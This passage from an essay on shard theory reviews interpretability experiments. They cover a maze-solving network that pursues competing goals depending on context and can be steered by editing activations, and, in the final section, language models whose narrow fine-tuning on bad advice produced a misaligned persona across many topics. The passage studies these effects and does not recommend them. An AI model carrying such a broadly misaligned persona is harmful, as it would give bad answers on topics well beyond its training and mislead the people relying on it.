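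When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes in which it had to choose between the two at a fork. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner and the distance from the fork to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The network was more likely to go for the cheese when these distances were short, so context affected which goal the network pursued.

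The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese shouldn't matter to an agent whose only goal is to reach the cheese quickly, since cheese on the next square can be many steps away if a wall is in between. Turner had predicted from shard theory that visual closeness would have its own effect. But when the team repeated the analysis on 10,000 new runs, leaving this distance out did not change the accuracy, so the evidence for the effect is weak.

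The researchers then examined the 128 channels halfway through the network, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers, and 11 of them appeared to track the position of the cheese. To test this, they replaced the numbers in those 11 channels with numbers from a different maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

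They could also redirect the network by setting just one of these 32,768 numbers to 5.5. It then often headed for the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for places near the route to the top-right corner, so the edit didn't give cheese-seeking complete control. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better, raising the average probability of each move along the direct path to the target from 0.647 to 0.695 in 13-by-13 mazes. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, which suggests that other parts of the network track it too.

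*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, a longer forum post, describes an experiment that bears more directly on extreme values. The team recorded the network's internal activity in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it. Subtracting the difference between the two recordings while the network ran made it ignore the cheese most of the time. Adding the difference, which should have strengthened the signal for cheese, did very little. One of the researchers suggested that the network was already detecting the cheese, so a stronger signal gave it no new information. If S3's utilities had entered a sum, doubling them would have doubled their effect. In this network, at least one way of amplifying a drive's input hardly increased its influence.

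These results show that one network can learn several goals and that which goal wins can depend on context. They are weaker evidence for subagents. The team first assumed that the network had exactly two goals, cheese and the corner, but corrected this in the forum account because the network sometimes went to neither. The team also admitted that a single, cleverly chosen utility function might predict the same behaviour. The network had no memory and couldn't reason about its training, so the experiments couldn't test whether a shard would protect itself or dominate a settlement.

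### Harmful personas

In Zhou and Rodolà's merging experiments, training language models narrowly on bad advice produced a persona that is, in shard theory's terms, a tendency triggered by many unrelated situations. Such a persona comes closer to controlling the whole system than a mouse's attraction to cheese does.

Although the persona affected answers on many topics, merging in a benign model weakened it more than it weakened the bad advice that training had directly reinforced. This fits the idea that a drive's strength depends on its history of reinforcement. The experiments varied each model's share of the merged weights, not the amount of bad advice in the training data, so they don't show how much bad data it takes for a persona to govern a model's behaviour in general. Misaligned answers on many topics also don't establish that a single subagent is producing them, since fine-tuning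 could have shifted many separate tendencies in the same direction.
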